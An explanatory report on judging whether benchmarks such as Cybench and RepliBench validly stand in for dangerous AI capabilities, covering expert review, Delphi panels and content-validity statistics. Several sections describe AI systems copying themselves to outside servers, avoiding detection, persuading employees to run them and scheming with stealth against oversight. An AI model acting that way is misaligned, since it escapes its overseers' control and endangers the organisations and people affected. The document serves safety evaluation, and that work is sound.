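# How expert judgement and converging evidence are used to judge whether a capability proxy is valid

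## What a capability proxy is and why its validity is hard to check

A capability proxy is a test or benchmark whose score is used as evidence about an AI ability that the test does not measure directly. AI developers, government institutes and risk analysts rely on proxies when the ability is dangerous, such as helping someone break into a company's network or make a biological weapon. Evaluators can't let criminals use a model in order to measure the harm, so they set safer tasks that resemble the dangerous one and infer the danger from the score. The proxy is valid to the degree that this inference holds. Evaluators would ordinarily check this by comparing a test's scores with the outcome they should predict, but for dangerous abilities they usually have no data on that outcome.

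### The basic terms, on two examples

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) consider a scenario in which a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, gets into its systems, installs malware, and then steals data or money or collects a ransom. They split the scenario into six components: the number of groups that would try, the number of attempts per year, the chances of success at three successive steps, and the financial damage. One of the three steps is building and deploying malware that works. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without a language model. Access to a model might raise that chance, and the size of the increase is the model's *uplift*.

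The *target capability* is what a scenario requires an AI system, or a person using one, to be able to do in the real world. Here, it is the ability to produce malware that works against a real company, with a model's help.

The proxy is Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. These are short exercises in breaking into a prepared system, and the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string of text, the flag. Each task has a first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed. Murray and colleagues picked five tasks. The easiest, finding a back door in a malicious script, took humans 7 minutes, and the hardest, getting past a web firewall to run code on the server behind it, took 330 minutes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also uses Cybench tasks as indicators of risk.

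Solving a cybersecurity puzzle only partly resembles committing a real attack. A puzzle has a planted flaw, and the solver knows that an answer exists. Someone attacking a company's network has no such guarantee, and staff may notice the intrusion. Murray and colleagues point out that no existing cybersecurity benchmark maps particular scores to concrete threats, such as whether a model could run a ransomware attack on its own.

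A *criterion* is an observed outcome against which someone could check the proxy. For the malware step, it would be a record of how often criminal groups succeeded when they used models with various Cybench scores. A *construct* is an attribute that analysts cannot observe directly and infer from scores, in this case skill at attacking networks. The inference from scores to malware depends entirely on the construct, because it assumes that a model solves the puzzles because it has this skill and that the same skill would help with the malware. The same reasoning applies to harmless abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis on benchmark measurement, says that users care whether a system can "do mathematics" because that general ability determines whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance.

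The other example comes from scenarios of misaligned AI, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and escapes their control. In many such scenarios, the system copies itself to outside servers and keeps running there. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks this capability with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of component skills, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time; by summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The Institute warns that the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and that success on them does not guarantee success in a real setting. There, a system would have to complete the steps in sequence without being detected, and the models did worst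 on the late steps of getting onto new machines and staying there.

### Why the criterion is missing

A direct test of the malware step would require recruiting attackers, giving half of them a model and having them all attack companies, which would be harmful and illegal. If a company consented, the attack would be an exercise with rules, and its result would be another proxy. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers studying biological weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns also have to fall back on safe, stylised tasks, and that performance on such tasks does not always predict what happens in real decisions, especially where people and AI systems work together.

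Waiting for real crimes does not solve the problem either, because police and security firms see some of the successful attacks but few of the failed ones. Without a count of the failures, researchers cannot calculate a success rate to compare with a benchmark score.

The difficulty is different for the self-copying system, since Murray and colleagues describe loss-of-control scenarios as "by definition unprecedented". That description now needs some care, because in May 2026 Palisade Research, a US group, reported an experiment in which models broke into computers, copied themselves onto them and used the copies to attack further machines. Euronews, in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), relayed the claim that this was the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication. However, Live Science reported in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer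 purely theoretical,' study finds* that the machines formed a chain of intentionally vulnerable systems. The experiment is a better proxy than a set of separate sub-tasks, because the models had to get through the whole chain. But it is still a proxy, and it doesn't show how a model would fare against networks whose owners are trying to keep it out.

The missing criterion matters most when proxies disagree. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 empirical studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, and found two on autonomous replication. Pan and colleagues reported evidence that models had the capability, while Black and colleagues tested sub-tasks and concluded that models fell short. Nobody had observed replication under real conditions, or a serious attempt that failed,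 which could have counted for one study and against the other. The reviewers rated the evidence on this property "speculative". They also left criterion validity out of their rating scheme because no gold-standard measure exists for any of the properties. For the most dangerous properties, they doubt that responsible research could ever produce evidence that generalises well to the real world. Weak evidence would then reflect limits on what researchers may do, and would not be a sign that the capability is absent.

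### Reliability and the kinds of validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated. It is easier to check than validity, which concerns what the result means, because the evaluator only has to run the test again. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, ran most of its tasks ten times on each model. If a model finds the flag in all ten runs of a puzzle, its score on that puzzle is highly reliable, but the nine extra runs don't show whether the puzzle measures skill with malware. Validity still requires some reliability, because a score that varies at random cannot track any capability.

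*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. The evidence comes in several kinds:

- *Content validity* is the degree to which a test's tasks are relevant to the target capability and cover all its parts. A set of puzzles about getting into a server may be relevant to the malware step and still leave out a part of it, such as keeping the malware hidden afterwards.
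- *Convergent validity* is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. Models that do well on Cybench should also do well on a differently built test of attacking skill, for instance a long exercise on a simulated company network.
- *Discriminant validity* is evidence that measures of different constructs agree less than measures of the same one. Uuk and colleagues raise a doubt of this kind about a benchmark of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), because its scores correlate moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge.
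- *Criterion validity* is agreement between the scores and an observed outcome. Psychologists call it predictive when the outcome comes later than the test and concurrent when the two come at about the same time.

Psychologists consider convergent and discriminant evidence together, using a table of correlations called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Writers use the term "construct validity" differently. Uuk and colleagues score content validity separately from it, while others treat it as covering all other kinds of validity.

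### How psychologists came to construct validity

Psychologists faced the problem of a missing criterion long before AI evaluators did. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. This was clear for some tests. An employer who gives applicants a block-manipulation test cares only about their later performance at work, and can correlate test scores with that performance. The maker of a spelling test can define the universe of words and sample from it. But a subcommittee of Paul Meehl and R. C. Challman had to apply the proposals to projective techniques, in which a clinician infers personality from a person's responses to ambiguous material. No observable outcome is equivalent to "latent hostility", and no agreed list of items covers it completely. The committee introduced the term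 construct validity for validation in such cases, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the logic behind it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

A construct, in their definition, is "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Investigators need construct validity whenever nobody accepts any criterion or universe of content as fully adequate to define that attribute. They give a good argument against simply nominating a criterion. Suppose a psychologist checks a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings, and one psychiatrist rated an otherwise easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than the drawing is, so calling the rating the criterion gives it an authority it doesn't merit.

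A set of predictions takes the criterion's place. The investigator writes down what the construct should and should not correlate with, then checks. In Cronbach and Meehl's invented example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and almost none with social class or vocational aims. Academic ambition would predict a different pattern, so the investigator rejects that interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that generates such predictions a nomological network. They insist that its author must state it openly enough for others to reject it, and that repeated negative results count against the claim. They also write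 that "rationalization is not construct validation", so a plausible story about why a test ought to work is not enough.

They also show how to put rough numbers on the result. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity, which leaves at most 84%. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound. Creativity thus accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation. The lower bound is tentative because the test and the laboratory problem may share something other than creativity, just as two hacking benchmarks made of similar puzzles may share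 something other than hacking ability.

On their account, a measure can start from fallible judgement and still become reliable. People first judged temperature by touch. The thermometer agreed with touch well enough to be taken seriously, then proved more consistent, and physicists came to trust it over touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale also began by agreeing with schoolteachers' judgements of their pupils. For dangerous AI capabilities, the closest equivalent is the judgement of specialists. The parallel is weak, because the teachers had watched their pupils work for months, whereas nobody has watched the self-copying system at all.

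### How much validity evidence benchmarks come with

Makers of AI benchmarks have taken up only part of this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them covering 2018 or 2020 to 2024. They cut these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a language model, whose screening they checked against human labels on 50 articles. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering how its makers defined what they wanted to measure, how they chose tasks and scored answers, and what they claimed.

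Of the 445 articles, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it measured. The reviewers counted evidence generously, including an author's argument that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. Stronger evidence was less common, with 35.2% comparing the benchmark with others of similar phenomena and 31.2% comparing it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results, so readers of most of the articles cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is more than noise.

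The percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers who independently coded a random sample of 46 papers had an agreement score of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, so it is a poor guide to many tests of dangerous capabilities. Still, most of the 445 benchmarks measure things like reasoning or code generation, and their makers could often compare scores with a real outcome, which the makers of a dangerous-capability proxy cannot do.

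### Four methods for working without a criterion

Analysts use four methods to judge such a proxy. In expert review, specialists judge, task by task, how closely the tasks resemble the real work and which parts they leave out. In a Delphi panel, specialists answer a question separately, see an anonymous summary of the answers and revise their own; Murray and colleagues used a modified version to turn Cybench results into probabilities for the malware step. Analysts can also compare independent evaluations of the same capability, on the reasoning that tests with different formats and makers are unlikely to agree by accident. Finally, they can apply the validity criteria of psychological testing to models' scores and test statistically whether the scores follow the pattern expected if the construct is real.

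## Stating the claim the proxy has to support

Whether Cybench is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from a Cybench score, so none of these methods can be used to decide whether it is valid in general. An analyst might use the score to rank two models by hacking skill, to estimate how much a model would help a crime group, or to argue that a developer can safely release a model. A score that is good evidence for the ranking can still be poor evidence that the release is safe.

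*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how researchers used the original procedure to rebuild the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. So ImageNet supports claims about which model classifies images better, but gives much weaker support to claims about how often a model will be wrong. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can rarely rely on rankings like this, because a developer has to know whether a model can help with malware, not just whether it hacks better than last year's model.

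### From a score to a decision

Michael Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) sets out a method for validating educational and psychological tests. The analyst first writes down every inference and assumption that leads from the scores to the conclusion, which Kane calls the interpretive argument. The analyst then builds the validity argument by gathering evidence on whether those inferences hold. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) describes validation as evaluating how plausible the claims based on the scores are. On this view, it makes no sense to call a test valid until someone has said what they want to conclude from it.

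Suppose a developer runs a model on Cybench's 40 puzzles and it solves 8. The developer wants to conclude that the model would add little to the crime group's 25% chance of getting its malware to work. That conclusion, and the release that follows from it, rest on four inferences:

| Inference | In the malware example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Observed performance to score | The model submitted 8 correct flags, so it scores 20% | It found the flags by hacking and not from memory, and the evaluators got its best effort |
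| Score to similar tasks | It would solve about a fifth of all puzzles like these | The 40 puzzles are a fair sample, and there are enough of them |
| Similar tasks to target capability (weakest link) | It would help the group little with real malware | Anyone who can help with malware can also solve such puzzles |
| Target capability to decision | The developer can release it | The remaining harm is acceptable, and criminals get no more from the model than the evaluators did |

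Evaluators can test the first two inferences with more runs and fresh puzzles. If the 40 puzzles were a random sample, a score of 20% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 35%, and more puzzles would narrow that range. Memory is a harder problem. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) consider a task in which a model has to find a flaw in some code. If the code was in its training data, the model may recall the solution. If the flaw is new to the model but publicly known, the model can look it up online. Evaluators can cut off the internet, but that makes the task less like a real attack, because real attackers have internet access.

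The inference from puzzles to malware is the weakest because checking it directly would require the criterion, which is missing. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a partial check, in which researchers measure how similar tasks are to one another and then require a proxy to predict performance on tasks within a set distance. They suggest a minimum R² (the share of variation predicted) of 0.25 on new data, so a proxy that only just passed would leave three-quarters of the variation unexplained. This check would be useful, but the dangerous task would still fall outside the range in which anyone had checked the predictions.

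Kane advises directing evidence at whichever assumptions look most doubtful. He complained that the professional testing standards of the time treated more sources of evidence as better but gave little help in choosing among them to validators, who could then collect whatever was easiest. Similarly, a developer who reruns Cybench fifty times to narrow the error bars gets a more precise score without testing whether the score supports the claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing Kane's image of a bridge, add that one failed span can bring down the inference even when the others hold.

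Not everyone accepts that the decision belongs in the chain. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that theorists have used "validity" for two incompatible concerns, namely what a score means and whether people should use it for some purpose. It is sensible to keep these apart, because two analysts could agree exactly on how much a model would help the crime group and still disagree about releasing it because they weigh the harm differently. But the analyst still has to know the decision from the start, because it determines which mistakes matter most.

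### Passing and failing support different claims

A developer who wants to release a model usually argues that it fails the proxy and therefore lacks the target capability. This argument requires passing the proxy to be *necessary* for the capability, so that every model with the capability passes. Someone who wants to restrict a model argues that it passes and therefore has the capability, which requires passing to be *sufficient*, so that every model that passes has the capability.

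Few proxies meet both requirements. Imagine 100 models, 20 of which really could help the crime group with its malware, and give them all an easy puzzle, like the malicious script that took people 7 minutes:

| | Has the target capability | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the easy puzzle | 19 | 40 |
| Fails the easy puzzle | 1 | 40 |

Of the 41 models that fail, 40 lack the capability, so a fail correctly indicates inability 98% of the time. Of the 59 that pass, 19 have the capability, so a pass correctly indicates ability 32% of the time. The puzzle is therefore good evidence for the developer's claim but nearly useless as evidence that a model is dangerous.

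A hard puzzle can do the reverse. Suppose 5 of the 20 capable models solve it, and 1 of the 80 others does. Then 5 of the 6 models that pass have the capability. Of the 94 models that fail, 79 (84%) lack it. But 80% of all the models lack it, so the developer learns almost nothing from a failure.

The figures also depend on how common the capability is. If 60 of the 100 models had it and the easy puzzle worked as before, 3 of them would fail, as would 20 of the 40 models without it. Failure would then correctly indicate that a model lacks the capability in 20 of 23 cases, or 87%, down from 98%. A proxy good enough to support a safety claim about one generation of models may therefore not be good enough for the next.

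These numbers are invented, and nobody can fill in the columns with real ones for a dangerous capability. Analysts have to argue about the two kinds of mistake separately, and each has a plausible cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that strong results on a reasoning task do not establish reliable planning, tool use or execution, which is a reason to doubt that a high score is sufficient for the capability. It also says that several moderate abilities may support effective action when someone combines them in a suitable workflow. A model could therefore be dangerous despite falling short on every separate test, so a high score may not be necessary either.

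### Routes that nobody foresaw

Most safety arguments from evaluations depend on necessity, the claim that a model must be able to do the proxy tasks in order to cause the harm. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) ask when this claim can be defended. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for each, and treat failure on the tasks as a sign of safety. The argument fails if the model could cause the harm in another way that doesn't require being able to do the tasks.

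Barnett and Thiergart think that necessity is potentially defensible for human misuse. The evaluators would have to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do, which takes a lot of specialist knowledge and is difficult when the attacker is a state. But the task is at least well defined, because criminals tend to reuse methods that have worked before, and investigators have records of those methods.

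They say it is unclear how anyone could justify the assumption for an AI acting on its own. Such a system might exploit weaknesses "in inhuman ways that don't require competence at the proxy tasks". For example, RepliBench, which tests self-copying, covers passing identity checks and buying computing power because a person setting up servers would have to do both. A model that fails both tests might still copy itself by persuading an employee to run it or by finding an unsecured machine.

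Barnett and Thiergart give no example of an inhuman route, but their argument doesn't need one, because they place the burden of proof on whoever claims that the list of routes is complete. However, their distinction between misuse and autonomy is less sharp than it looks. A criminal who tells an AI agent to get money out of a company and then leaves it alone for a week has let the agent choose the route, so evaluators of that misuse scenario face the same difficulty as evaluators of the self-copying system.

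### Arguing from bottlenecks

The best reply is that evaluators don't have to foresee every route if all the routes require the same step. If they show that the model can't do that step, it doesn't matter how inventive it is at other steps.

Cybersecurity researchers already look for bottlenecks, though in a different sense. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, chose seven typical kinds of attack from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, then used incident data and experts' cost estimates to find the stages that are hardest for attackers. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources. This is a good way to find where AI would save attackers the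 most effort. But a stage that takes a lot of resources may still be avoidable, and attackers have good reason to look for a way round it.

Whether the malware step is necessary depends on how the claim is worded. Working malware is necessary by definition if the claim is that the model won't help the group carry out a malware attack, but optional if the claim is that the model won't help the group steal money from the company. The misuse that Rodriguez and colleagues catalogue includes help with fraudulent business emails, which can get a company to pay a criminal without any malware.

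Google DeepMind relied on a bottleneck of this kind when it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for severe harm that had needed no stealth. They found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the Knight Capital failure of 2012, in which bad code sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

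The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were accidents, so they don't show that someone intending harm could have got the same change past the same controls. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe financial harm. Still, CrowdStrike shows that one ordinary-looking change with privileged access can do enormous damage, and DeepMind had supported its premise about stealth with little more than an analogy to human employees. The reviewers judged that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

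Even a real bottleneck can be hard to cover with a single test, because steps that are truly unavoidable tend to be very general. A self-copying system must get hold of a computer to run on, but no single test covers every way of doing so. Evaluators can test whether the model can buy one from a cloud provider, but a model that fails might still get one another way. The argument holds only if the step is necessary for the harm and the proxy is necessary for the step. If experts are 90% confident of each, and the two doubts are independent, the probability that the argument holds is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

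Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, offer a different defence based on testing the easiest harmful scenarios. If a model can't help with an unsophisticated attack, it is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This works as long as what is easy for people is also easy for models, an assumption Barnett and Thiergart question. Goemans and colleagues concede that developers may be unable to foresee new kinds of attack, so they ask developers to watch for them after release and revise the safety argument when one appears. Monitoring is a reasonable safeguard against frauds that start small, but a poor one when the first success would be a catastrophe, or when the developer has published the model's weights and can't recall them.

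An inability claim is therefore easier to defend if it names the routes it covers. Specialists can examine a claim such as "This model can't help the group build malware by any method in our list." The final verdict settles how much a safety case can rest on that claim.

### What to fix before asking an expert

Vague terms make a claim much harder to assess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a threshold where a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm with a biological weapon, and notes that someone has to quantify "meaningfully". Barrett and colleagues had to supply their own definition of severe harm before they could review DeepMind's argument. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant one team or all of Google's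 roughly 185,000 employees.

An analyst should write down at least seven things before consulting anyone. The entries for the malware example are illustrative:

| What to fix | Possible entry for the malware example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A ten-person crime group with one competent programmer |
| Resources | $50,000, ordinary hacking tools and paid access to the model |
| Time allowed | Three months |
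| Defences | Standard security software and a staffed security team |
| Number of attempts | One attempt against each of five companies |
| Required success rate | Malware runs undetected for two days in at least 35% of attempts, against 25% without the model |
| Findings against the proxy | Results that would make the analyst withdraw the claim |

The choice of actor can change which tasks belong in the test. Gekker and colleagues consider an attacker who is a software developer employed at the target. Researching the target from outside is no longer a critical skill, because the developer already knows the organisation. The capability to test is instead moving between machines inside the network without setting off standard security software.

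The claim must state the number of attempts along with the success rate. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. If the question doesn't specify the number of attempts, two experts who agree completely about the group's abilities could answer 25% and 76% because they read the question differently.

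Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree on the threshold while designing the evaluation, so that nobody can argue about it once the results are in. Analysts should also agree at that stage on which findings would count against the proxy, a step they are more likely to leave out. In the malware example, they should reject the inability claim if a model does badly on Cybench but helps testers build working malware on an isolated network. They should reject the claim that a high-scoring model is dangerous if testers with its help do no better than testers without it. If a model's score drops sharply on newly written puzzles, they can't use the original score for either claim.

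## Having domain experts review the tasks for realism

Once the claim is written down, an analyst can ask specialists whether the proxy's tasks are good enough to support it. Such reviews are the main source of evidence for content validity. They don't require a criterion, because the reviewers compare the tasks with work they know, not with an outcome. But reviewers only catch flaws they can see in a task. Experts vetted two prominent AI benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, but later audits found errors in many of their tasks.

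### Choosing the reviewers

Reviewers should have done the kind of work the tasks are meant to represent, and they should not have written the tasks. Someone who wrote a task knows the intended solution, so they will find it hard to notice when the instructions leave out something a solver needs.

A panel reviewing the phishing scenario should include both penetration testers and incident responders. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks, so testers know what an attack involves, although they work under agreed rules and don't risk prison. Incident responders investigate real attacks, so they know criminal methods better, but only from attacks that somebody noticed. A distinguished cryptographer who has never attacked or defended a company network would add less than either.

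Nobody has firsthand experience of an event that has never occurred, so the best an analyst can do is divide the scenario into steps and find reviewers with experience of each one. For a system that copies itself to outside servers, the reviewers might include a cloud provider employee who blocks accounts opened under false identities, an administrator who sets up servers, and a researcher who studies worms (programs that spread from machine to machine).

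Each of these people can judge whether a task resembles the step they know. None of them has seen one system carry out all the steps in sequence, or knows how an AI might do a step in a way no person would, a possibility that worried Barnett and Thiergart. Researchers who study loss of control can help list the routes to it, but they have no more experience of it than anyone else. The analyst should therefore record which steps each reviewer has done. On a panel of ten, perhaps two people's ratings of the cloud-account tasks deserve much weight.

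### What to ask them

Reviewers should work separately, as members of a Delphi panel do, so that a confident colleague can't sway them. Each reviewer gets the written claim, including the actor, resources and defences, and exactly the instructions and files that the model will get. Before seeing any tasks, they list the steps that the real work requires. They then give each task three separate ratings:

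| Rating | Question | A reason to mark down a hacking puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the real work need the skill that the task tests? | It requires breaking a cipher that companies no longer use |
| Realism | Are the conditions like those of the real work? | The solver knows there is a flaw, and nobody is watching the network |
| Scoring | Do all correct answers pass and all wrong ones fail? | The flag is in an unprotected file, so a solver can find it without hacking |

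A single overall rating would not distinguish a realistic task with a broken answer key, which the analyst can fix quickly, from a correctly scored task that has little to do with the real work. Reviewers should also explain their ratings. Genareo (2023), in *Calculating CVR*, recommends leaving space for written comments or interviewing the reviewers afterwards. A comment such as "the tests expect a function name that the instructions never mention" is more useful to the analyst than a low rating.

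Finally, the reviewers compare the whole set of tasks with the steps they listed at the start and say what is missing.

### Turning the ratings into numbers

The oldest widely used measure comes from employment testing. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed it in 1975, when, as Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, recount, American civil rights law and several court cases had put pressure on employers to show that their tests matched the jobs. Each reviewer marks a task "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If *n* of *N* reviewers mark it essential, its *content validity ratio* is

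(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if every reviewer calls the task essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. If 8 of 10 reviewers call a puzzle essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.60. This is just below 0.62, the cut-off for ten reviewers in a table that Lawshe published and his colleague Lowell Schipper calculated.

The cut-offs are meant to rule out agreement by luck. If all ten reviewers decided by coin toss, eight or more would say "essential" in 56 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, or 5.5% of the time. Nine or more would do so in 11 outcomes, or 1.1%. Lawshe accepted a 5% risk, so the puzzle needs nine votes, a ratio of 0.80.

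Lawshe never explained how Schipper had calculated his figures, and both men had died by the time others tried to reconstruct the calculation. Wilson and colleagues noticed that the cut-off rises from 0.75 for eight reviewers to 0.78 for nine, although it otherwise falls as panels grow. They thought this was an error and produced a new table. Under their method, the cut-off for ten reviewers is 1.645/√10 = 0.52, so the puzzle would pass.

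Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, showed that the original table was sound. For panels of ten or more, Schipper had used an approximation, (1.645√*N* + 1)/*N*, which gives 0.62 for ten. The 1 in the formula allows for the fact that votes come in whole numbers, and Wilson and colleagues had left it out. They had also misread the output of a spreadsheet function, so their count of the votes needed was one too low for every panel size. The jump between eight and nine reviewers is real, because seven votes of eight are 87.5% and eight of nine are 88.9%. Ayre and Scally advise against using the 2012 table and give exact cut-offs, some of which are:

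| Reviewers | Votes needed | Lowest passing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 13 | 10 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.30 |

Requiring more agreement than chance would produce is an odd standard for specialists, and it works badly with both small and large panels. If 80% of all penetration testers would call a puzzle essential, a random panel of ten would produce the necessary nine votes only 38% of the time, so it would usually reject the puzzle. A panel of forty can approve a task even if fourteen members object, and those fourteen might be the only ones who have done the step in question.

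Nursing researchers generally use a different measure, the *content validity index*. Reviewers rate a task's relevance from 1 to 4, and the index is the share who give it a 3 or 4. Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, like the index because it is easy to compute and understand, but they add a correction for chance. If *A* of *N* reviewers approve, the probability that exactly that many would do so by tossing coins is *P* = C(*N*, *A*) × 0.5^*N*, where C(*N*, *A*) is the number of ways to choose *A* people from *N*. The corrected value, a form of the kappa statistic, is

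(index − *P*) / (1 − *P*)

With 8 approvals out of 10, *P* is 45/1,024 = 0.044, so the corrected value is (0.80 − 0.044)/(1 − 0.044) = 0.79. The correction is larger for small panels. Four approvals out of five also give an index of 0.80, but the corrected value is 0.76.

Polit, Beck and Owen treat an uncorrected index of 0.78 or more as good, so eight votes out of ten pass on this measure but fail on Lawshe's. This is partly because reviewers judge whether a task is relevant for one measure and whether it is essential for the other, and a task can be relevant without being essential. But the cut-offs would give different results even if reviewers answered both questions the same way. An analyst who chooses the measure after seeing the votes can often choose the verdict too, so the measure should also be fixed in advance.

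The index for a whole set of tasks can be calculated in more than one way. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers used two methods, often without saying which. One averages the index over all tasks, and the other is the share of tasks that every reviewer approved. If nine of ten reviewers approve each task, the first method gives 0.90 and the second gives 0.

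### Ten good tasks that miss three steps

None of these numbers can reveal a missing task, because reviewers only vote on the tasks in front of them. Suppose an analyst breaks the phishing scenario into seven steps and assembles ten tasks, each of which at least nine of ten reviewers call essential:

| Step | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Research the company and its staff | 1 |
| Write an email that an employee will trust | 0 |
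| Get a first foothold on a machine | 4 |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 3 |
| Move to other machines | 2 |
| Keep the malware hidden | 0 |
| Collect the money without being traced | 0 |

Every task passes Lawshe's test with a ratio of at least 0.80, yet the set covers only four of the seven steps (57%). Wilson and colleagues describe good practice as checking both whether each item reflects the part of the domain it is meant to represent and whether the items together cover all aspects of the domain. Lawshe's ratio addresses only the first, and adding ten more excellent puzzles about footholds would still leave three steps uncovered.

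Evaluators should expect these gaps, because tests tend to leave out the steps that involve other people. A puzzle about getting into a machine is easy to write and to score automatically, but a test of persuading an employee or staying hidden needs someone to persuade or someone watching for the intrusion.

The gaps most weaken a claim that the model can run the whole attack. A claim that it can't may still hold if the model fails a step that no attacker can avoid. Reviewers are more likely to spot such gaps if they list the attack's steps before they see the tasks. If they see ten puzzles about servers first, they will probably think of the attack as a problem about servers.

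### Faulty scoring in reviewed benchmarks

The best-documented failures of expert review come from software engineering. SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads an issue, which is a report of a bug or a missing feature, and changes the code. Evaluators then run tests that the model hasn't seen, taken from the change the project's developers made to resolve the issue. The model succeeds if its code passes all of them. OpenAI used the benchmark as a capability proxy, one of several measures of how well its models could act autonomously, and suspected that broken tasks were making the models look weaker than they were.

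OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company recruited 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 tasks. The developers first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 for two faults: a description too vague to work from, and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that even one developer rated 2 or 3 for either fault, along with tasks that had other serious problems.

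This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI picked 500 of the remaining 540 or so for the new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2%. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is what we would expect if the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

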